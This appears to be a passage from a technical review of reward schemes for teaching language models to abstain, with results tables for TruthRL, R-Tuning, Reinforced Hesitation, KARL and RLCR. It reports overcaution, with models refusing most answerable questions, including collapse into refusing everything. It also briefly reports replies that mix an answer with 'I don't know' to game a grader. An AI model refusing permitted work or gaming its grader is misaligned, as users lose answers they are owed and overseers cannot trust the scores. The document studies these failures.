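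The remedy suits defective questions better than gaps in knowledge. Refusing a solvable problem earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model still does best by guessing. The refusal rates on factual questions, which reached 99%, are also hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues tested no answerable ones. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a penalty of L = 1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages to consult. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieved pages:

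| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 21 |
| Three-outcome reward, L = 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 |

The three-outcome reward more than halved the wrong answers and raised accuracy by 8 points. The right-or-wrong row is the better comparison because it separates the effect of the penalty from the general benefit of training. Relative to that row, the model gave 3.7 fewer correct answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, a loss of 0.18 correct answers per error avoided. This change raises the score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.18.

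The pattern was similar for both model families, with and without retrieval. These figures are averages over the four question sets:

| Model | Right-or-wrong: correct, wrong | L = 1: correct, wrong | Correct answers given up per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no retrieval | 28.6%, 70.6% | 18.6%, 12.9% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 36.7%, 63.3% | 31.0%, 20.5% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrieval | 47.9%, 50.1% | 37.6%, 14.6% | 0.29 |
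| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | 52.2%, 47.7% | 44.4%, 18.8% | 0.27 |

The models did not always follow the threshold. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, all four scored slightly below zero at L = 1, so they would have done better by never answering. Stronger models also gained less from training. On CRAG, training raised Llama 3.2 3B's score by about 25 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by about 11.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 in place of 0. By the threshold formula given earlier, these correspond to penalties of 1/3 and 3, so the test amounts to a small comparison of penalties:

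| Abstention reward | Equivalent L | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best, but they scored the models at L = 1, the penalty this reward implies. At L = 3, the model trained with the equivalent of L = 3 does best. The experiment supports matching the training penalty to the harm an error causes, but doesn't show that L = 1 is best in general. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the abstention reward in the same way, over a range equivalent to penalties from about 0.03 to 1.86.

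The choice of check made a larger difference. *TruthRL* normally used a language model to judge answers. With a simple rule-based check instead, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. The earlier analysis predicts this result at L = 1 if the check rejects more than half of good answers, but *TruthRL* doesn't report the check's error rates. Even a good check may not prevent excessive abstention, since *KARL* (2026) reports that training with the same three rewards can collapse into abstention early on.

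### R-Tuning and overcautious fine-tuning

An older approach teaches abstention by example instead of by reward. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer its training questions and sorted the questions by whether it was right. They then fine-tuned it to add "I am sure" after the answers it had known and "I am unsure" after the rest. The resulting models refused 87% to 99% of unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused at most 35%.

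A variant that replaced the unknown answers with phrases such as "It is not known" made some models very reluctant to answer. On multiple-choice exam questions in subjects covered by its training, LLaMA-7B answered fewer than 10% and got 46% of those right. OpenLLaMA-3B answered 6% and got 22% of those right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had not learned which questions to abstain on.

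Wei and colleagues compared their method with a similar version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was correct, they made "I don't know" the target answer. Without retrieval, the R-Tuned Qwen model abstained too often. It gave about as many wrong answers as the one trained with L = 1 (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many correct ones (9.8% against 18.6%). With retrieval, it abstained too rarely. Both models got about 38% right, but the R-Tuned one got 35.6% wrong, compared with 14.6%.

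The harm from overcaution was clearest on GSM8K, a school mathematics test unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. The R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, while the original model got 83.0% right. It lost about eight correct answers for each error it avoided. No penalty would make this model the best choice, because either the original model or one that never answered would score higher. The model trained with L = 1 abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

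A likely reason is that training on fixed examples never corrects a model for abstaining too often. Under GRPO, an abstention earns less than the group's average reward once enough of the other responses to the same question are correct. Fixed labels can also become outdated. When Wei and colleagues added a reward for abstaining on questions that the original model could not answer, the score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the fact that what the model could answer changed during training.

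### Reinforced Hesitation and the size of the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their three-outcome training Reinforced Hesitation. Their experiments are the clearest test of penalty size because they trained a separate model for each value of L and kept the other settings nearly identical. They started with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Qwen3-1.7B had to work out which of five to seven people were knights. A third of the puzzles were hard, with nested conditions.

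With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues report that with penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2% and the model abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. But they also report 77.5% correct answers and 19.5% abstentions for a penalty of 1, which leaves about 3% wrong, so the error rate at that penalty may be slightly above 2%.

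At L = 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. A developer who stopped at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was too high. At L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* offers a theory of such collapses, which the next section explains.

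Most of the improvement came from the smallest penalty. Raising L from 0 to 1 lost about one correct answer for every two errors avoided. The published scores imply that the L = 10 model got about 66% right and 0.5% wrong, so raising L from 1 to 10 lost more than four correct answers for every error avoided.

### Results on mathematics and medicine

The team repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column below compares each row with the one above it:

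| Training penalty (L) | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Correct answers given up per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 7.6 |

Over the whole range, the model gave up 25.6 correct answers per hundred problems to avoid 8.7 errors, or about 2.9 per error. It gave up very few correct answers per error avoided in the first step and many in the last, as the threshold formula predicts. When L rises from 5 to 10, a model that follows the rule exactly stops giving answers whose odds of being correct lie between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1. It should therefore give up between five and ten correct answers per error avoided, and the measured ratio was 7.6. The ratios for the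 steps from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 5 also fall within the expected ranges. The ratio for the step from 1 to 2 doesn't, but it is unreliable because errors fell by only 0.2 points.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether the models declined the right problems by checking how the L = 0 model did on them. It got 88.5% of all the problems right, but only 33.6% of those that the L = 1 model usually declined and 75.2% of those that the L = 10 model usually declined. Although 75.2% is a lot of correct answers to withhold, it is still below the 91% needed to justify answering when the penalty is 10.

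On medical exam questions, the same method made a weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B, abstain on most questions at high penalties. It answered every question with 50% accuracy at L = 0, 54% of questions with 59% accuracy at L = 1, and 7% with 87% accuracy at L = 5. At L = 10 it abstained on 99.6%. This may be the right policy rather than a training failure, since none of the medical models reached 91% accuracy even on the questions they answered. Before penalty training, stating the penalty as an instruction had almost no effect, and raising it from 1 to 5 changed the model's abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%.

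### Scoring each model at every penalty

A developer may not know the cost of an error exactly, or the cost may change after training. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore scored each model at every penalty, including those it had not trained with. These are the MATH results per hundred problems, from a separate run with one answer per problem:

| Training penalty | Scored at L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
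|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 67.1 | 34.4 | −20.2 |
| 1 | 88.3 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 55.8 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 80.9 | 74.9 | 57.1 | 27.3 |
| 5 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 51.6 | 39.2 |

At test penalties of L = 0, 1 and 10, the model trained with the same penalty scored highest. At L = 2 and L = 5, the model trained with the next lower penalty scored highest, by a point or less. The model trained with L = 2 came within about 2 points of the best at every penalty up to 5 but fell 12 points short at L = 10. The model trained with L = 10 fell about 20 points or more short at penalties of 0 and 1. If the harm from an error is uncertain but probably moderate, a moderate training penalty is safer.

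The logic puzzles gave a more extreme result. The L = 0 model scored 84 points per hundred puzzles with no penalty for errors and −236 with a penalty of 20 points per error. With that same 20-point penalty, the L = 10 model scored 56, while the model trained with L = 20 would score 0 because it never answered. When training with a very large penalty makes a model stop answering, training with a smaller one can produce a better model, even for a user who applies the larger penalty.

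Keeping several models also allows questions that one declines to be passed to another. The team asked the L = 10 model first, then sent each declined problem to the next less cautious model. On MATH, a chain that ended with the L = 1 model got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, with an average of about 1.5 queries per problem. The L = 1 model alone scored almost the same at L = 1, so the chain added little at that penalty. A single model given the penalty in its prompt would be simpler, but the one the team trained adjusted only weakly to the penalty.

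### Small models and short answers

The Reinforced Hesitation models have at most 4 billion parameters, and most of the other experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion. *TruthRL* includes one run with a 70-billion-parameter model, whose average score rose by about 8 points. None of these studies tested a comparable range of penalties on a frontier model. The MATH figures are also slightly inflated, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which stage of each model's training to report.

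All the questions had short answers that software or a judging model could compare with a reference. None of these rewards checked a quotation or citation, so they penalized wrong answers but not correct answers with bad support. Even this simple check made mistakes on MATH, where 10% to 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation, though these made up about 1% of all responses.

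The models also had to abstain in a set form, such as writing "I don't know" in the space for the final answer. This makes abstentions easy to count but gives the models no credit for hedging or for a partial answer. The prompt for the logic puzzles included an instruction to abstain if the model could not finish within about 4,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Before training, the model reached the length limit on about 90% of the hard puzzles. In 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions, the model mentioned time or effort, for example "This is taking too long". Some models may therefore have abstained because they ran out of space, and might have answered correctly with a higher limit.

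## How penalty training can end in refusing everything

With a penalty of 20, a rational answerer would answer any question it was more than about 95% sure of, but the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with that penalty ended up abstaining on every puzzle. This happened because reinforcement learning improves a model in many small steps rather than comparing all possible policies and picking the best. Each step changes the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward from the model's current state, and the same parameters affect its responses to every question. If most answers in a batch lose points, the quickest improvement may be to make the model less likely to answer anything.

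*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can then get stuck at or near total abstention, which the paper calls collapse.

### Three conditions for collapse

The first condition is that answering every question loses points on average, which happens when the model's average accuracy is below the confidence threshold. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, so the threshold is about 82%, and the model gets 25% right on four-fifths of the questions and 95% right on the rest. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. Answering only the easy questions is the best policy and earns an average of about 0.15 points per question over the whole set. Abstaining on everything earns 0, and answering everything loses about 2.4 per question.

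The second condition is that the questions share a limited internal signal. In the theory, a model's tendency to answer is a baseline common to all questions plus an adjustment for its confidence in each answer, and the confidence signal has a fixed range. Lowering the baseline avoids losses on hard questions but also makes the model answer fewer easy ones. In the example, the losses outweigh the gains by about 17 to 1, so training lowers the baseline. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate setting for each question would not collapse but settle close to the right threshold.

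The third condition is that abstention is a discrete action, meaning that the model either answers or abstains in each sample. An abstention earns 0 whether the withheld answer was right or wrong, so the model gets no information about questions it has stopped answering. In the kind of model the theory covers, removing any one of the three conditions prevents the collapse.

A developer can check the first condition by scoring the starting model on the training questions at the planned penalty. At least 33 models scored below zero at L = 1 on AA-Omniscience, the factual test described earlier. According to Che and colleagues, penalty training on such questions would initially push these models towards abstention if each model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a sharp cutoff.

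### Why the reward and the KL pull fade together

To see why the KL term may not prevent collapse, let g be the chance that the model answers a question, and let v be the log-odds of answering, log(g/(1 − g)), which started at v₀. For each question, training pushes v by an amount proportional to

g(1 − g) × [(1 + L)p − L − β(v − v₀)],

where p is the chance that the answer is correct and β is the coefficient of the KL term. The first part of the bracket, (1 + L)p − L, is the expected score from answering. The last part is the KL pull, which grows as v moves away from its starting value.

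Both parts are multiplied by g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Training can reward only the answers the model samples, and a model that almost never answers samples almost none. The KL term has the same weakness because it is also an average over the model's own outputs.

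Abstaining on everything also produces only a small total KL divergence, log(1/0.12) or about 2.1 for a model that used to answer 88% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, that subtracts less than 0.1 points per question, while answering everything in the example loses 2.4. Standard training doesn't measure the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's outputs. If it did, the divergence would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, which would keep the model answering some of the time. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, fades in the same way as the KL pull.

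The model therefore quickly stops answering and then barely changes. Under the theory's conditions, its average reward stays below zero, and the gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The model can eventually start answering again, because training still slightly favours answering easy questions, but the delay grows exponentially with how much the confidence signal has to strengthen.

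In a simulation with L = 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the best policy answered 47% of questions and earned about 0.2 points per question, but the model trained with the penalty was still answering none after 10,000 units of training time. At L = 1, the simulated model's average accuracy of 55% was above the threshold, and the model did not collapse into refusing everything.

### Experiments on Qwen models

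Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using trivia questions and a penalty of 4.5. The model answered correctly 15% to 35% of the time on four-fifths of the training questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. It had to begin each reply with a marker for answering or refusing, so they could read its exact chance of answering from the probabilities of the two markers.

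On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000, the median was at most 0.00002. The model still got 94% to 97% of the questions right when it was forced to answer, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer them.

A control run used the same random draws and KL term but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median chance of answering an easy question stayed at 1.000, so the losses on hard questions caused the collapse on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the KL gradient on a test batch was below a billionth and the reward gradient was zero, compared with a reward gradient of 108 in the control run.

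The larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although it began more cautiously, answering only 51% of the questions it was able to answer. Its median chance of answering easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 by about step 7,900. The mean recovered only to 0.65, so the model still tended to refuse some easy questions. This was a single run, and the recovery time could easily differ in another. Many abstention experiments last at most a few hundred steps, and a developer who stopped that early would have seen only the collapse.

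The team chose the mix of questions to satisfy the first condition, and the markers made abstention an unusually clear-cut choice. The results therefore show that a capable model can collapse, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, where a model can phrase a refusal in many ways.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with a fixed reward for "I don't know" and a larger one for a correct answer. The model got 70% right before training. A run collapsed if the model ended up answering at most 20% of the test problems. No run collapsed when the rewards set a threshold below the model's initial accuracy, but the runs did collapse when the threshold was far enough above it.

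### How GRPO can erase the size of the penalty

The models that Che and colleagues trained in full collapsed under a method that did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, or spread. GRPO normally does, which creates a second problem once answers become rare. Take a group of eight responses with one wrong answer and seven abstentions. The mean reward is −L/8, so the wrong answer is 7L/8 below the mean. The standard deviation is √7 × L/8. Dividing one by the other gives the wrong answer's advantage:

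(−7L/8) / (√7 × L/8) = −√7, or about −2.65.

The penalty cancels out. A single correct answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of +√7 by the same calculation. The size of L affects the advantages only if the group contains both correct and wrong answers:

| Group of eight responses | Response | L = 1 | L = 4.5 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong, seven abstentions | Wrong | −2.65 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
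| One correct, seven abstentions | Correct | +2.65 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| One correct, one wrong, six abstentions | Correct | +2.00 | +0.92 | +0.66 |
| One correct, one wrong, six abstentions | Wrong | −2.00 | −2.59 | −2.63 |

When answers are so rare that a group almost never contains more than one, an answer gets +√7 with probability p and −√7 with probability 1 − p. The average push towards answering is then proportional to 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half, so the model learns as if L were 1, even if the developer set it to 4.5 or 99.

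With L = 4.5, this affects questions on which the model is between 50% and 82% likely to be right. Training makes the model answer these questions less often while answers are frequent, and more often once answers are rare. If each question could settle independently, the model would end up giving about one answer per group of samples. The group size would then determine how often it answered, and raising the penalty would have little effect.

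Che and colleagues checked this by training a simple four-parameter answering rule on the real model's confidence signal. Once answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had nearly the same effect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar cancellation in agents that earned an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Changing the weight of that reward tenfold made no clear difference, and training collapsed at every setting.

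One response is to leave out the division by this spread, as the variant called Dr. GRPO does. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the three methods differ mainly in how they handle the spread. Removing the division restores the effect of the penalty's size, but it doesn't prevent collapse, as the Qwen experiments show.

Removing the division can also cause trouble when the reward has several parts. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained to use software tools reached about the same average accuracy with and without the division (30.2% and 29.3%), but the share of its outputs in the correct format fell from 76% with the division to zero without it. A developer who rewards citation format as well as correct answers should therefore track the two separately after removing the division.

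DAPO, another common recipe, discards groups in which every response earned the same reward, such as eight abstentions, and samples new ones. The discarded groups provide no training signal, and Che and colleagues prove that replacing them leaves the expected effect of the reward per sample unchanged. Each step is larger but needs proportionally more samples, so the model still collapses after the same amount of sampling.

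### Why TruthRL avoided collapse

*TruthRL* trained models with a fixed penalty, and the models kept answering many questions except in the run with a rule-based check. Che and colleagues offer two reasons. First, *TruthRL* used L = 1, so the threshold of one half that GRPO applies to rare answers was also the intended threshold. Second, the first condition may not have held, because retrieved pages can raise average accuracy above 50%.

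The published results partly support this account. Before training, 53% of the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave on CRAG with retrieved pages were correct. The account is less convincing for the models without retrieval, which averaged below 40% accuracy over the four question sets even after training with a right-or-wrong reward. Yet the versions trained with L = 1 still answered about a third to a half of the questions.

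The same reward caused more abstention in *KARL*, which applied it to Natural Questions. Before training, 41% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 34% of Qwen2.5 7B's were correct, both below the threshold. After training, Llama abstained on 54% of the questions and Qwen on 83%. In runs with the smallest batch size, 64, abstention reached 100% and learning stopped.

*KARL* calls this an "abstention trap" and traces it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affected how often the model abstained. Abstaining earns more than a wrong answer at any positive penalty, so every such group makes abstention more likely. A smaller penalty doesn't weaken the effect, because reward differences are divided by the spread of rewards in the group.

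### Rewarding abstention by difficulty

Several methods let the model abstain but vary the reward for doing so. In *KARL*, the model responds to each question eight times. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The model is therefore penalized for abstaining only on questions it has shown it can answer.

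Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward and half use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which groups with no correct answers have no effect. This lets the model improve its answers without learning to refuse everything. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. Using only the new reward from the start gave Llama more abstentions and fewer correct answers, while using only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage eliminated abstention. The second stage couldn't restore it because there were no abstentions left to reward.

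The table gives results on Natural Questions, with the score at L = 1 calculated from the published percentages:

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed L = 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
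| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed L = 1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, *KARL* | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

For Llama, the method beats the fixed penalty at L = 1. For Qwen, it gives more than twice as many correct answers but almost five times as many wrong ones, so it scores better only when L is below about 0.75. *KARL* ranks its own method first for both models, but its reliability score gives 0 both to a model that always abstains and to one that is always wrong.

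The method also implicitly sets a low confidence threshold for answering. If the other seven responses are all answers, a model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1 for answering and 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1 for abstaining. The two are equal when p is about 20%, which is the threshold a penalty of about 0.26 would set. This suits a developer who mainly wants to keep correct answers, but it is too low for one whose users need 90% confidence.

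*TIAR* keeps the rewards for L = 1 and changes the advantages after GRPO has calculated them. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's answers, excluding abstentions, that are correct. In the Hector example with two correct answers, two abstentions and four failures, this raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to about 0.63. If all the answers are correct, it lowers the advantage of abstaining by 1. Because the change comes after GRPO's calculation, it doesn't affect the advantages of correct and wrong answers. An earlier version changed the reward instead, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

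The reported gains are small. Compared with the unadjusted reward, *TIAR* improved a combined measure of justified and missed abstentions on 17 of 31 question sets and accuracy on 11 of 24. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps on 656 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The method also isn't designed to prevent collapse. It strengthens the push towards abstention when a group of responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and it has no effect when every response is an abstention.

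### Adjusting for the refusal rate

*To Answer or to Abstain* deals with collapse more directly. Its method, AWA-RL, trains a search agent with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable reward for abstaining. The team first estimates the chance p that a version of the agent that never abstains will answer each question correctly, counting anything below 5% as 5%. The basic reward for abstaining is then

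1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A smaller γ lowers the reward for abstaining. The team's preferred value is 0.2, which implies a threshold of about 25% for a model that knows its own accuracy. With γ = 1, the threshold is 50%.

During training, the program compares the batch's refusal rate with the rate expected from these estimates. If the agent refuses too often, the reward for abstaining falls, reaching −1 if the agent refuses everything in the batch. If it refuses too rarely, the reward rises. The program smooths the refusal rate over several steps and changes the reward only in increments, so one unusual batch has little effect.

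These are averages over three sets of questions that require several searches. "From scratch" means that reinforcement learning started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, while the prepared agent had first trained on 5,000 examples of successful searches:

| Starting point | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
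| From scratch | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% |
| Prepared agent | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| Prepared agent | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| Prepared agent | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% |

In training from scratch, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led to almost total refusal, even though answering has the higher expected reward whenever the model is more than 5% confident. *To Answer or to Abstain* attributes this to refusing being easier than a long search. GRPO probably contributed too, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 responses with one refusal and 15 wrong answers that earn 0, the refusal's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether its reward is 0.05 or 1.

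For the prepared agent, AWA-RL and the fixed reward of 0.20 produced nearly the same number of wrong answers, about 28 and 27 per hundred questions, but AWA-RL produced four more correct ones. Compared with no reward for abstaining, AWA-RL lost about 0.15 correct answers for each error avoided. However, it may not help an agent that already refuses every question. A group made up entirely of refusals provides no training signal, even when each refusal earns −1, so the adjustment has to take effect while the agent still answers some questions.

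### Changing the questions or the schedule

A developer can also remove the first condition by adding easier questions or lowering the penalty. In the example with accuracies of 25% and 95%, easy questions would have to make up about 81% of the mix at L = 4.5. If the mix stayed the same, the penalty would have to drop below about 0.64, far from the intended value.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest a reward schedule for a similar problem. Their model could either prove that a statement did not follow from given facts or claim without proof that it did. The unproved claim earned a fixed reward, as abstention does. When training began with a generous reward for valid proofs and later reduced it, the model kept choosing "does not follow" in at least 67% of the cases where that was correct. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and none was above 47% after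 160 steps.

The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty and raise it once accuracy passes the next threshold. This is more promising for reasoning tasks, where practice improves accuracy, than for obscure facts that the model never learned. Che and colleagues instead propose removing abstention from training and having the model report its confidence, which the next section covers.

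### Warning signs in training logs

The average reward is the number that developers usually watch, and it can be misleading. In the example above, a model that answers everything earns −2.4 points per question. If it answers 10% of the time regardless of difficulty, it earns −0.24, and at 1% it earns −0.02. The curve looks like steady improvement while the model is becoming useless. These signs are more informative:

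| What the log shows | What it means |
|---|---|
| Average reward rises towards zero and levels off while coverage falls | The model is avoiding losses by not answering. A model that follows the threshold and has some questions worth answering should end above zero. |
| Coverage falls on questions the model nearly always got right before training | If it still answers them correctly when forced, it has lost the willingness to answer, not the ability. |
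| More and more groups consist entirely of abstentions | These groups provide no training signal. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, about 99% of groups of eight are like this. |
| Most groups that include abstentions have wrong answers but no correct ones | Nearly every update that affects abstention makes it more common. |
| The reward and KL gradients both approach zero at low coverage | Training has stalled, although it may look as if it has finished. |
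| More replies mix an answer with "I don't know" | The model may be exploiting the grader. |

The last sign is ambiguous replies that could avoid the penalty. In *KARL*, using a language model judge to sort replies into correct, wrong and abstaining encouraged such replies. *KARL* switched to a simple text search for abstentions and sent only the remaining replies to the judge.

A fall in coverage isn't always permanent. The logic-puzzle model trained with L = 10 went back to answering most easy puzzles, and Qwen2.5-7B recovered after thousands of steps. A developer should therefore save a copy of the model before coverage drops and track coverage on easy questions separately. If that coverage shows no sign of recovering within the training budget, it is better to resume training from the saved copy with a smaller penalty or an easier mix of questions.

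## Training stated confidence and applying the penalty later

Training with a fixed penalty gives a model one level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues needed five models to cover penalties from 0 to 10 on MATH, and a developer who serves both quiz players and pharmacists would also need more than one. A single model can cover many penalties in two ways. It can answer every question during training and state its confidence, so that software can later withhold the answer if the stated confidence is below t = L/(1 + L). Or the developer can vary the threshold in the training prompts and let the model learn when to decline.

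### Averaging the reward over every threshold

Training a model to state its confidence requires a reward that doesn't depend on any particular penalty. Wu and colleagues derive one by averaging the three-outcome reward over all thresholds. The usual penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so they first rescale the scores. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1. The threshold is still t under these scores.

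Suppose the model states a confidence c. Software gives the answer at every threshold up to c and abstains at every threshold above it. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average reward has two parts:

- Below c, the software gives the answer, which contributes c if it is correct and −c if it is wrong.
- Above c, the software abstains, which contributes the integral of 2t − 1 from c to 1, or c − c².

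The total is 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit

2cY − c² = Y − (c − Y)².

This is a point for being correct minus the squared error in the Brier score. If the answer's true probability of being correct is p, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. For an answer that is 80% likely to be correct, the rewards are:

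| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |

An honest model earns p² on average, so it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be correct.

The developer can weight some thresholds more heavily than others. Wu and colleagues tried this with thresholds near 0 and 1. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it raised the ratio of correct to wrong answers more than equal weighting did, but it made the stated confidence less accurate.

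They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with the equal weighting. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, which has 100 very hard problems, and on SimpleQA, which tests facts that the training did not cover. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the score per hundred questions at L = 1 if software withholds answers stated with less than 50% confidence.

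| Test | Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Calibration error | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | −25 |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 18 |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 40 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, no further training | 6.2% | 0.821 | −80 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 5.8% | 0.459 | −40 |
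| SimpleQA | GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 43.8% | 0.098 | 17 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. Calibration error on SimpleQA fell by almost half, but the model remained so overconfident that it would have scored better by never answering.

They also tested a method that needs no written confidence. PPO trains an extra network to predict the reward, and when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, this prediction is an estimate of the chance of being correct. The estimate had the lowest calibration error of any method on BeyondAIME (0.061) but transferred poorly to SimpleQA (0.665).

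### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues had already trained models with the same reward, Y − (c − Y)², in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, in which the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. The team removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about facts, science, mathematics and common sense:

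| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

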